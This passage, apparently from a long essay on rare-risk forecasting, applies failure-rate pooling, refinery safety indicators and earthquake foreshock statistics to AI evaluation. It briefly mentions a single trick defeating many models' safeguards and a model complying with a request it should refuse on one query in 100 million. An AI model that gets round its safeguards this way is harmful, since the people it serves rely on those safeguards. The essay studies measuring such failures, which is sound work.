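$$P(x \mid a, b) = \frac{\Gamma(a+x)}{\Gamma(a)\,x!}\left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{t}{b+t}\right)^{x},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all the plants and chooses the a and b that make the product largest. Kelly and Atwood obtained 2.1 and 23 in this way. According to them, analyses for the NRC have used the method widely. It usually makes the answer look more certain than it is, because it ignores the uncertainty in a and b. It also uses the plant's own failures twice, once to fit the curve and again to update it.

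The choice of method hardly mattered for the power losses. A full Bayesian calculation, with a weak prior on the two parameters, gave the same average and the same 90% range for the rates (0.02 to 0.20). Replacing the gamma curve with a lognormal one, which has a longer upper tail, raised the average only from 0.09 to 0.10.

The choice of curve mattered far more for a set of digital control components whose failure rates ranged over orders of magnitude. The average rate was 0.09 with a gamma curve. With a lognormal curve, it was 0.29 when the prior on the curve's parameters was narrow and 1.1 when Kelly and Atwood widened that prior. The median stayed near 0.01 in all three cases. Most of the increase in the average came from the extreme upper tail, where there were no data, and the average of 1.1 was higher than the rates of more than 95% of the population. Kelly and Atwood suggest using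 the median in such cases, but an analyst who wants the expected number of failures needs the average.

More years of data don't necessarily solve this problem. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, point out that even if every plant ran long enough to reveal its exact failure rate, ten plants would still provide only ten rates from which to estimate the curve, so the prior on a and b would never lose its influence. They also repeated calculations for ZEDB, a German database of nuclear component failures. For three plants with one failure in 17,000 hours among them, their lower limit on the failure rate was less than a third of the database's, although both calculations used a gamma curve. One difference was the range of a and b each allowed. The results agreed better for 12 plants with 18 failures.

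Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003), in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, tried to avoid assuming a curve for how failure rates vary across plants. They divided the possible rates into four bands and estimated the share of plants in each. They tested this on a plant with no failures, alongside four others with 5 to 100 failures each. The other plants' records raised its estimated rate by 18% when it had run for 100 hours without a failure, but made no difference when it had run for 10,000. The analyst still has to choose the band edges, and early calculations were somewhat sensitive to that choice.

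### Which systems belong in one pool

All these methods assume the plants are exchangeable. This means the analyst, before seeing the failure records, knows of no relevant difference between the plants and would make the same predictions if somebody shuffled their names. The plants can still have different failure rates, as long as the analyst can't tell beforehand which ones are worse.

Exchangeability depends on what the analyst knows, so a pooled figure can be reasonable and still badly wrong for one plant. The NRC's standard failure probability for sumps, for example, was badly wrong for Davis-Besse. Once engineers knew about that plant's debris and unsuitable paint, they could no longer treat it as exchangeable with the others.

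Analysts must also choose how many years of records to pool. The NRC's risk models take their failure rates from industry-wide estimates, which *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) updated with data to 2020. Earlier editions typically used data from 1998 onward. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, the 2020 edition mostly used only the latest 15 years because plants had kept improving. Older records would have made current plants look worse than they are, but discarding them leaves fewer failures to count. For many of the events that start accidents, analysts still needed longer periods.

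When analysts know how systems differ, they can sometimes pool only the parts that are alike. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, suggests this for driverless cars. Each car's own record shows how often it drives in each kind of condition, while the whole fleet's record shows how dangerous each condition is. The car's accident probability per mile is then

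$$P(\text{accident}) = \sum_i P(\text{condition } i)\,P(\text{accident} \mid \text{condition } i).$$

Suppose accidents happen 0.1 times per million miles on easy roads and once per million on hard ones. A fleet that does 90% of its driving on easy roads averages 0.19 accidents per million miles, but a car that does 80% of its driving on hard roads averages 0.82. Using the fleet's average for that car would understate its risk more than fourfold. Popov demonstrated the method on invented examples because the accident databases he examined in three countries lacked the necessary detail.

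### When no system has ever failed

Empirical Bayes pooling works only if some plants have recorded failures. If none has, the best-fitting average rate is zero, however short the records are, and Bunea, Charitos and colleagues note that a version of the method based on the mean and variance of the observed rates can't be applied.

A full Bayesian calculation still gives an answer, but the prior largely determines it. Suppose 100 plants have each run for ten years without a failure. Each of the populations below had the same 37% chance of producing that record, so the data give no reason to prefer one to another:

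| a | b (years) | Average failures a year at a new plant | Chance that at least one of the 100 fails in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 63% |
| 0.014 | 10 | 0.0014 | 44% |
| 0.0042 | 1 | 0.0042 | 24% |
| 0.0022 | 0.1 | 0.022 | 14% |

In the top row, the plants differ moderately and all of them carry some risk. In the bottom row, nearly all plants have almost no risk, but a very few fail repeatedly. After ten years without a failure, the existing plants are probably among the good ones. A new plant has no such record, and its average rate is 22 times the figure in the top row. That rate is also seven times the zero-failure bound for 1,000 plant-years (0.003 a year), because that bound holds only if every plant has the same rate.

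This is a serious problem for leading indicators, which are useful only if some systems are more dangerous than others and the readings show which. An analyst can build an indicator into the model by letting the average rate depend on the reading zᵢ:

$$\text{average rate for system } i = e^{\alpha + \beta z_i}.$$

If β is zero, the indicator doesn't help predict failures. Estimating β requires data on actual failures, and pooling records across plants doesn't reduce the number needed. Detecting that one of two equal groups has twice the failure rate of the other still takes about 68 failures, more than twice as many as the 29 power losses.

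### AI models as a population

To estimate a new AI model's risk from the records of other models, as analysts do with reactors, a developer would have to adjust for differences in capability. Modern language models have similar architectures and overlapping training data, which is some reason to expect similar faults. But developers build each new model to be more capable than its predecessors, so they know in advance of a difference that may affect its risk. Without an adjustment for that difference, the models aren't exchangeable.

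The similarities also reduce how much the models can reveal about the population. If the failure rates of n models all have correlation ρ with one another, then for estimating the population's average they are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 models count as 1.9 and 100 models count as 2.0. A handful of companies make most of the leading models, so a correlation of that size is plausible, though it is an illustration and not a measurement. Models that share a flaw can still be good evidence about each other. They are much poorer evidence about a model that someone builds differently.

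Failures can also happen together. If one trick defeats the safeguards of 20 models on the same day, the gamma-Poisson model counts 20 separate failures, when the true number may be closer to one. A long period in which nobody finds such a trick would likewise count as 20 separate clean records. Reactors can also fail together, as they did at Fukushima after the tsunami, but they don't all receive the same inputs within hours of each other.

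Researchers have begun to use hierarchical models for AI, mainly on test results, which are plentiful. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models on three sets of questions and uses pooling to stabilize the results from a set with few questions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) pools repeated tests of a single AI system. Its method can treat prompt templates as members of a population, much as the nuclear studies treat plants, and estimate how much performance varies between them. This could show that a system is less reliable under some instructions than others, but would provide no evidence about a different system.

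*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) comes closer to a population of models. It combines results from nine benchmarks for AI agents. Each agent consists of a model and a "scaffold", the software that lets the model carry out tasks. The analysis separates the part of a model's performance that persists across benchmarks from the part tied to a single benchmark, without assuming that the second part will carry over to a new one. This is possible because some models and scaffolds appear on several benchmarks. Where groups of results share no models, scaffolds or benchmarks, the priors can still produce a number for comparing them, but no data support it.

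*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes how older models' results can also make testing a new model more efficient, by helping to choose which questions to ask it. When the older results predict the new model's answers poorly, uncertainty about its ability shrinks more slowly. Testers can discover this mismatch because the new model answers questions immediately, but they can't check predictions of a catastrophe this way when no model has yet caused one.

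Pooling is more promising for individual steps in a causal model, where people can run trials and count the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares novices who had help from a language model with novices who had only the internet, and pools successes and failures across five tasks to estimate how much the model changed the chance of success. An analyst could use such an estimate for one step in a model of biological misuse, as the NRC uses pooled generator records for one step in a model of a reactor accident. The analyst would still need other evidence on whether anyone would attempt an attack and whether success at those tasks would make an actual attack more likely to succeed.

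## The Texas City refinery: low injury rates before an explosion

Oil refineries seem to have the outcome data that reactors lack, because some of their workers get hurt every year. Before 2005, BP judged the safety of its refineries largely by their injury rates. Its refinery at Texas City, near Houston, was doing well by that measure. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

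According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet and showed the level falling while the tower filled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, the pressure rose, and relief valves released the liquid into a drum whose stack opened to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

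### What managers saw beforehand

American companies usually measure injuries by the total recordable incident rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Most injuries that need more than first aid are recordable, and BP counted each death as one injury. In July 2004, Texas City's managers told BP's head of refining that the site's rate was the "best ever". Three workers died there that year. BP's refining executives considered intervening but decided not to because the injury rates had improved.

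On the Board's recommendation, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker. The panel explained why managers trusted the injury rate. The law required companies to record injuries, so the figures were easy to compare, and BP's were better than the industry average and improving. Everyday hazards also caused most of the deaths BP knew about. In 2003, driving accounted for 70% of deaths among its employees and contractors. There was no agreed measure of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases.

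BP did collect some figures on process safety at Texas City:

| | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment (leaks and spills) | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety action items closed | 95% | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,788 |

The rise in leaks is much too large to be due to chance, though better reporting could explain part of it. But the number of overdue inspections, which had been 8,050 in 2000, fell. Someone watching only that indicator would have thought the plant was getting safer.

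The most specific warnings concerned the equipment that failed. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Three of these were not in any BP database, and BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups.

In a site plan dated eight days before the explosion, staff also warned that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The refinery's past death rate was enough to support that prediction. Texas City had 23 deaths in the previous 30 years, and at that rate the chance of at least one death is 54% over 12 months and 68% over 18 months.

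### The accident triangle

The accident triangle goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. The triangle, with the major injury at the top, combines the claims that these proportions are fixed and that accidents at every level have the same causes. If both are true, halving the number of accidents without injury also halves the number of major injuries.

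Nobody can check Heinrich's original ratio, because his records have not survived. Most of his "major" injuries were far less serious than a death, let alone an explosion. Later editions of his book applied the ratio to 330 similar accidents involving the same person, a much narrower claim than the one managers took from it.

Texas City's managers relied on a version of this idea. In 2001 they attributed 90% of the site's injuries to unsafe acts, and in 2004 their staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked. The observation program did not usually examine equipment or management.

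National figures don't fit a fixed ratio of recordable to fatal injuries. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recordable injuries in private industry fell from 4.4 per 100 full-time workers in 2006 to 2.8 in 2019, a drop of 36%. Over the same period, fatal injuries among all workers fell from 4.2 to 3.5 per 100,000, a drop of 17%.

Studies of particular industries have given the triangle more support. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) examined more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with a higher number of less severe incidents were also more likely to have a death. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of 240 incidents on British railways, divided into near misses, cases of damage, and injuries or deaths. Of 21 types of cause, only three differed significantly in frequency between the groups. With so few incidents, the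 study could have missed moderate differences, but it supports the idea that incidents of different severity share causes. For example, a train driver who passes a red signal may hit nothing or may hit another train.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

Even where small and large harms share causes, an injury rate may be too noisy to show anything. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) tested this with records from a collaboration with ten construction companies. According to ENR's *Civil Engineering Professor Challenges Conventional Wisdom on Measuring Jobsite Safety*, the question arose because construction's injury rate had fallen for a decade without a matching fall in its death rate.

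If a company has one recordable injury in 200,000 hours, its rate is 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. With seven injuries in 980,000 hours the rate is 1.4, and with 24 in 6 million hours it is 0.8. The second company looks much safer, but the difference could easily be chance. To report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company needs

$$\left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}537 \text{ injuries},$$

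or about 300 million hours of work. Texas City's 1,800 BP employees would have taken over 80 years to work that long. At a true rate of 1.0 they would have about 18 recordable injuries a year, and chance alone could make the annual rate anything from about 0.6 to 1.5. A "best ever" year might therefore mean nothing at all.

Hallowell and colleagues found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths. That much randomness is expected when injuries are so infrequent. The lack of association is harder to interpret, because if 97% of a measure's variation is noise, its correlation with anything else can't exceed about 0.17, even if the underlying risks match perfectly. The study is therefore a good reason for managers not to use short-term injury rates to predict deaths, but it doesn't show that injuries and deaths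 have different causes.

The size of the dataset is also puzzling. The study reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, over 17 years according to Hallowell and colleagues' 2020 version. That would require about 96 million full-time workers, more than ten times the American construction workforce. A total of 3.26 billion hours, or about 96,000 workers, would be plausible for ten companies. The confidence interval calculations don't depend on the total number of hours, but the result about deaths does.

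### When a lesser harm can stand in for a greater one

Even with better statistics, the injury rate would have been a poor measure of explosion risk. Suppose a refinery has 20 recordable injuries a year, 19 from falls, cuts and strains and one from a release of flammable material. Managers then run a safety campaign and cut the maintenance budget. Injuries from falls, cuts and strains drop from 19 to 9, while injuries from releases rise from one to two. The injury rate falls by 45%, but the risk of an explosion doubles if it is proportional to the number of releases.

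In general, if a share sᵢ of the lesser harms is of kind i, and each of these has a probability rᵢ of growing into a catastrophe, then

$$\text{catastrophes per lesser harm} = \sum_i s_i\, r_i.$$

Falls and cuts almost never escalate to an explosion, so their r is practically zero. A count of all injuries tracks the danger only while the mix of injuries and each kind's chance of escalating stay the same. A safety program usually changes the mix, because it works better on some hazards than on others. The same problem arises with road-crash severity levels when a car avoids some types of crash better than others.

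A lesser harm can therefore serve as a proxy for a greater one only if both arise in the same way and the greater one needs only a few more steps. The eight earlier releases from the stack meet this condition far better than a sprained ankle does. But the chance that a release would escalate varied with whether the vapor ignited and how many people were nearby. BP put more people nearby by parking trailers next to the unit, and even a perfect count of releases would not have shown that change.

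Some researchers now separate hazards by how much harm they could do. Hallowell's group at the Construction Safety Research Alliance has proposed measuring how often workers facing high-energy hazards, such as heavy suspended loads, have a control that would protect them even if someone made a mistake. This measure leaves out most of the minor injuries that dominate the recordable rate.

### Four tiers of process safety events

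The Baker panel asked BP to help develop an agreed set of process safety indicators for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010, as Recommended Practice 754. Its four tiers form a new triangle, made up only of events and conditions related to releases:

| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases that are large or have serious consequences | The explosion |
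| 2 | Smaller releases with lesser consequences | Some of the 607 losses of containment |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Liquid rising beyond safe limits in the tower |
| 4 | Work that keeps the defences in order | Overdue inspections and unfinished repairs |

Companies can compare and publish Tier 1 and Tier 2 results because the standard defines those tiers in detail. Each site chooses its own Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures, and the results are mostly not shared outside the site. This lets sites choose measures that suit local hazards, but makes it hard for outsiders to test whether those measures predict releases. There is little published evidence on whether they do.

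Testing whether Tier 2 events predict Tier 1 events is feasible. If 100 refineries averaged one Tier 1 event a year each, they would take about eight months to produce the 68 events needed to detect a doubled rate. A positive result would not be surprising, though, because size often determines whether a release is Tier 1 or Tier 2. It also wouldn't show that either tier predicts disasters. Tier 1 ranges from a leak that makes one worker miss a day of work to an explosion that kills 15, and nearly all Tier 1 events are at the milder end.

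BP's refineries show how slowly evidence on disasters accumulates. In 2005, the Toledo refinery in Ohio had 99 losses of containment, more than five times as many as Carson, the next highest of the four refineries other than Texas City. Toledo had a fatal naphtha release and fire, mentioned in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), but not until 2022. Because 17 years had passed and equipment and staff had changed, the fire provides almost no evidence about whether the 2005 count was a good forecast.

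### The argument over "leading" and "lagging"

The American standard treats Tiers 1 and 2 as lagging indicators and Tiers 3 and 4 as leading ones. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins had questioned these terms in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009), arguing that neither the Baker panel nor Britain's Health and Safety Executive used them consistently. The panel called a leak a lagging indicator, for example, because something has already failed to hold the liquid in. But a leak is also a leading indicator of an explosion, because it comes before one.

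Hopkins thought it mattered little whether an indicator was labelled leading or lagging. In his view, a company should ask whether the indicator shows how well its defences against major hazards are working. If those defences fail often enough to give a meaningful rate, the company can count the failures; otherwise, it should measure their condition directly.

The journal *Safety Science* published a set of replies, including one by John Wreathall called "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!" Johnny Dyreborg was less willing to drop the distinction between leading and lagging indicators, because calling one measure a leading indicator of another implies a causal relation between them. That relation can be tested, but testing it is the step companies most often skip. Hopkins's advice helps them choose plausible indicators, but they can't use it to estimate how much the probability of an explosion changes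 when, for example, the number of overdue inspections doubles.

### Paying for low counts

For 2003 and 2004, the recordable injury rate was the only safety measure in Texas City's bonus program. It made up 10% of the bonus, compared with 50% for controlling costs. The Baker panel warned that bonuses tied to injury rates can discourage workers from reporting injuries. BP's own investigators found no direct evidence of deliberate under-reporting, but thought the bonus could have had that effect. The site's 2005 plan listed staff "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk.

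Fear of blame can discourage workers from reporting incidents, as can fear of losing a bonus. In the panel's survey, 46% of Texas City's operators disagreed that managers cared more about correcting hazards after an incident than about assigning blame, compared with 7% at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State.

If workers report 80% of injuries one year and 40% the next, the recorded rate halves although nobody is safer. Deaths and explosions are much harder to hide, so under-reporting shrinks the base of the triangle but not the top. Under-reporting may explain some of the gap between the national trends in injuries and deaths. It also makes comparisons between companies unreliable, because the company with the most reported incidents may simply be the most honest. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem.

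Awards for low injury rates add to the pressure. A refiners' trade association gave the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, its gold award for safety in 2006 and 2007, according to Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*. In April 2010 an explosion there killed seven workers. The case shows only that the award was for something other than preventing explosions, not that low injury rates are a bad sign, since many refineries with low rates have never exploded.

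Texas City had tried the obvious remedy of paying bonuses for process safety measures instead. Its process safety manager said that the share of action items closed on time had fallen since 2003, when the site removed that measure from the bonus formula. This suggests that the bonuses had improved the recorded closure rate. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff habitually ticked off safety tasks they had not done, including critical steps in the tower's startup procedure.

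## Earthquake foreshocks: real warning signs that are usually false alarms

Unlike BP's managers, seismologists have a warning sign that nobody can alter to earn a bonus, and decades of records of what came after it. Smaller earthquakes sometimes precede a large one nearby by hours or weeks. Seismologists call these foreshocks, but only after the large earthquake (the main shock) has happened, because until then they look like any other small earthquakes.

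### How often a larger earthquake follows

In southern California, about 6% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometers (Jones, 1985, *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California*). The larger one is seldom a disaster, since the chance that a magnitude 3 shock is followed by one of magnitude 5 or more is below 1%.

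Gasperini, Lolli and Vannucci (2016), in *Relative frequencies of seismic main shocks after strong shocks in Italy*, examined Italian records from 1960 to 2014. They counted what followed shocks of magnitude 4 to 5, which frighten people but rarely do much damage. The table gives the share of these shocks with a destructive earthquake within 30 kilometers:

| Time after the first shock | First shock 4.0–4.5, then 5.5 or more | First shock 4.0–4.5, then 6.0 or more | First shock 4.5–5.0, then 5.5 or more | First shock 4.5–5.0, then 6.0 or more |
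|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| One week | 4.1% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| One month | 6.3% | 0.5% | 9.7% | 2.3% |

These are small percentages, but in the first minutes and hours the risk is about 10,000 times its normal level.

Foreshocks look much more reliable when you start from main shocks and look back. Chen and Shearer (2014) found at least one foreshock before 53% of 64 Californian main shocks. A later study that counted much smaller foreshocks found them before nearly 72% of main shocks, according to PreventionWeb. These figures measure sensitivity, the share of main shocks that come with a warning. They don't show the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings followed by a main shock. Counting smaller foreshocks raises sensitivity but also adds many false alarms, because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit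 drop in magnitude.

Gasperini, Biondini and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective short-term forecasting experiment in Italy*, measured both quantities for a simple alarm rule. They covered the country's seismic areas with 190 overlapping circles, each 30 kilometers in radius. Whenever a shock of magnitude 4.4 to 4.8 struck inside a circle, the rule raised an alarm there for three months. They tested the rule on records from 1960 to 2019, when 14 destructive sequences began with an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more.

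The rule caught 6 of the 14 earthquakes. Its alarms covered only 1% to 2% of the available time and area, so alarms placed at random would probably have caught none. But only 9 of its 617 alarms (1.5%) came before one of those earthquakes.

Even this record somewhat overstates the rule's performance, because the researchers chose the magnitude range using the same data. Two of the six successes gave 67 and 13 seconds of warning. The rule missed the strongest earthquake of the period, in Irpinia in 1980. It also missed one in the Po plain in 2012, which had a magnitude 4.2 foreshock. A lower threshold would have caught that earthquake but raised more alarms everywhere else.

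The sensitivity of 43% comes from only 14 earthquakes and could be anywhere from 18% to 71%. It is more certain that the positive predictive value is low, because its whole plausible range is roughly 0.7% to 2.8% if the alarms are independent. People can learn that most alarms are false long before they learn what share of earthquakes the alarms miss.

The value of a warning also varies by region. *Foreshock statistics and their possible relationship to earthquake prediction* (Console, Murru and Alessandrini, 1993) found that the short-term chance of a larger shock rose about 150-fold after moderate shocks in part of central Italy. In the Po Valley, only 1 of 82 possible foreshocks was followed by a larger earthquake.

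### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in January 2009. Residents felt many of them, and some schools evacuated. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local technician, issued predictions based on radon gas, and at least two were false alarms. The strongest shock so far, of local magnitude 4.1, came on 30 March. The next day a government commission of experts concluded that there was no reason to call such a sequence "a sure precursor of a strong event".

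At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people and left about 20,000 buildings destroyed or uninhabitable.

The experts' statement was correct, but residents and officials needed to know how far the risk had risen and whether that justified action, and neither question required a sure precursor. The Italian government then appointed an international commission, whose report was published as *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011). According to the report, a standard model of how earthquakes trigger one another put the risk on the eve of the disaster at 5 to 25 times the long-term level across a wide area, and at about 100 times that level close to the foreshocks. The chance of a large earthquake on that day was still far below 1%. The commission found that, in general, short-term probabilities can rise by orders of magnitude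 and remain below 1% a day.

How far below depends on the model. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, compared several for L'Aquila:

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of magnitude 6.3 or more within a day |
|---|---|
| Long-term average | 1 in 440,000 |
| Standard triggering models | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
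| Recent number of small shocks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Recent number and sizes of small shocks | 1 in 220 |

(The paper prints the long-term figure as 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, but its own estimate of one such earthquake every 1,200 years gives 1 in 440,000.)

The last estimate is so much higher because the mix of sizes had changed. Normally there are ten times fewer earthquakes for each step up in magnitude. In the last week before the disaster there were only about 4.6 times fewer, so larger shocks made up more of the total. The model extends this ratio over the five steps from magnitude 1.3, the smallest that the network recorded reliably, to 6.3:

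$$\left(\frac{10}{4.6}\right)^5 \approx 50.$$

The fiftyfold increase is an extrapolation from tiny earthquakes to a destructive one, much like extending a curve of close calls in traffic to a collision.

California had a similar scare that March, when a magnitude 4.8 shock struck near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. Estimates of the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake within three days ranged from 0.09% to 4%, according to *Fundamental questions of earthquake statistics*. The higher estimate came from the method in *Prediction probabilities from foreshocks* (Agnew and Jones, 1991), which takes into account whether a nearby fault could produce a very large earthquake. No magnitude 7 earthquake followed, but even if the true chance was 4%, that would happen 24 times out of 25, so the outcome hardly helps to choose between the estimates.

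### Why most alarms are false

Positive predictive value depends on three quantities. Let b be the base rate and s the sensitivity. Let f be the false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. Out of N cases, bN are dangerous and sbN of those set off the alarm. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and f(1 − b)N of those set it off too. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

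$$\text{PPV} = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}.$$

Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, and that an indicator catches 90% of the dangerous cases and has a 5% false alarm rate. In a million cases, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms, or 0.18%, would be real.

The indicator is still informative, because the risk is 18 in 10,000 after an alarm, up from 1 in 10,000 beforehand. Catching every dangerous case would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.18% to 0.20%, while halving the false alarm rate would almost double the current share.

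For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must be as common as true ones:

$$f = \frac{sb}{1-b} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9999} \approx \frac{1}{11{,}000}.$$

By the rule of three, testers need about 33,000 harmless cases with no false alarms to show at 95% confidence that the rate is this low. They can collect these cases without waiting for a catastrophe, so this is easier than measuring sensitivity, but they must know that all of the cases were harmless.

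### When a probable false alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is nearly always false can still justify action if the possible loss is large enough. Jordan and colleagues state the usual rule. If acting costs C and would avoid a loss L, and the probability of the harm is p, then act when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. Evacuating a town saves the people but not the buildings.

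Gulia and colleagues applied this rule to L'Aquila. In one version, evacuation costs $50 per person per day and a life is valued at $1 million, so C/L is 1 in 20,000. Evacuation is then worthwhile for anyone whose chance of dying in an earthquake that day is higher than that. This chance is the probability of the earthquake multiplied by the probability that it would kill the person. If the earthquake has a probability of 1 in 220, evacuation is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 1.1% chance of dying if it happens. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises to 50%.

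Whether the risk passed the threshold therefore depends on the model. By the highest estimate, the risk to people in the weakest buildings, such as those with mud or dry-stone walls, passed it three days before the disaster. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) had concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and advised concentrating on the weakest buildings and the poorest soil. Gulia and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs testing on many past sequences, including those that led to no main shock. Until then, nobody knows how often the model would prompt an unnecessary evacuation.

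The value placed on a life also matters. At $10 million, even the 1 in 10,000 estimate would justify moving people who had more than a 5% chance of dying. Cheaper measures, such as putting emergency services on alert, make sense at probabilities too low to justify an evacuation. The commission recommended setting out in advance which actions to take at which probabilities.

### The cost of repeated alarms

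The simple rule leaves out what a false alarm does to the next one. Jordan and colleagues count lost credibility among the costs of official action, and note that authorities can lose it by failing to warn as well as by overreacting. If each false alarm does damage worth T, the rule becomes

$$pL > C + (1-p)T.$$

When nearly all alarms are false, this adds almost the whole of T to the cost of every alarm.

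Repeated false alarms can make a warning less useful because people stop responding. The Italian rule produced about 68 false alarms for each correct one. As a hypothetical example, if each false alarm made 2% of the people still responding stop, then after 68 false alarms only about a quarter of the original responders would respond to the correct one.

That calculation assumes the same people hear every alarm. The 617 alarms were spread over 190 circles and 60 years, so each circle averaged one about every 18 years. Residents who heard only their own circle's alarms might keep trusting them, but a national audience would hear about ten a year.

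### An AI evaluation that triggers a pause

AI developers can face the same problem when they set a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer tests whether each new model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and pauses the release of any model that scores above the threshold. The test measures this ability, which may be common even though a catastrophic attack would be rare. The absence of an attack therefore wouldn't show that the pause was a false alarm, though critics might call it one.

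Say that 30% of new models have the ability, and that the test again has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate for detecting it. The share of alarms that are correct about the ability is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.305} \approx 89\%.$$

Now suppose that 1 model in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe if released without a pause, and that only models with the ability can do so. The test catches 90% of these as well, but it raises an alarm for 30.5% of all models. The chance that a model which sets off the alarm would cause a catastrophe is

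$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.305} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}400}.$$

Nearly nine in ten alarms correctly identify a model with the ability, but only 1 in 3,400 correctly predicts a catastrophe. A more accurate test would hardly change the second figure. Even a perfect test of the ability would flag the 30% of models that have it, and only 1 in 3,000 of those would cause a catastrophe.

The pause may still be worthwhile. Suppose it costs $100 million, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the safeguards added during the pause would prevent half of all such catastrophes, making the avoidable loss $500 billion. At a risk of 1 in 3,400, the expected saving is about $150 million, more than the pause costs. Without a test result, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the expected saving is only $50 million, so pausing every model would cost more than it saves. In this example the test is useful because it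 changes the decision, even though a catastrophe would almost never have followed.

But the answer depends on a base rate that nobody has measured. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the expected saving from pausing after an alarm drops to about $74 million, which is less than the pause costs. An AI developer has to estimate the base rate from a causal model or expert judgement, because it has no record comparable to the centuries of earthquakes that seismologists can use.

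People will also find it harder to keep trusting the alarms if they judge them by the catastrophes they prevent. A developer that releases ten models a year would pause about three of them, and could take 1,000 years to pause one that would have caused a catastrophe. Long before then, managers would probably raise the threshold or stop pausing. They can get feedback much sooner by checking whether each flagged model has the ability the test is meant to detect, for example in a trial that compares novices who use the model with novices who don't. If about 89% of alarms prove correct, staff have good reason to keep trusting the test as a measure of ability.

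## Language models: forecasting outputs too rare to see in testing

Seismologists have to wait for the next large earthquake, but the developer of a language model can generate as many outputs as its computing resources allow. That is still far fewer than the model produces in actual use. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and people may then send it billions a day.

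*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that, on one query in 100 million, complies with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries has a 99% chance of finding no failures, while ten billion queries in use would produce about a hundred. By the rule of three, a test that finds no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million.

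### Elicitation probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. The same query can therefore get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single output shows the behavior in question:

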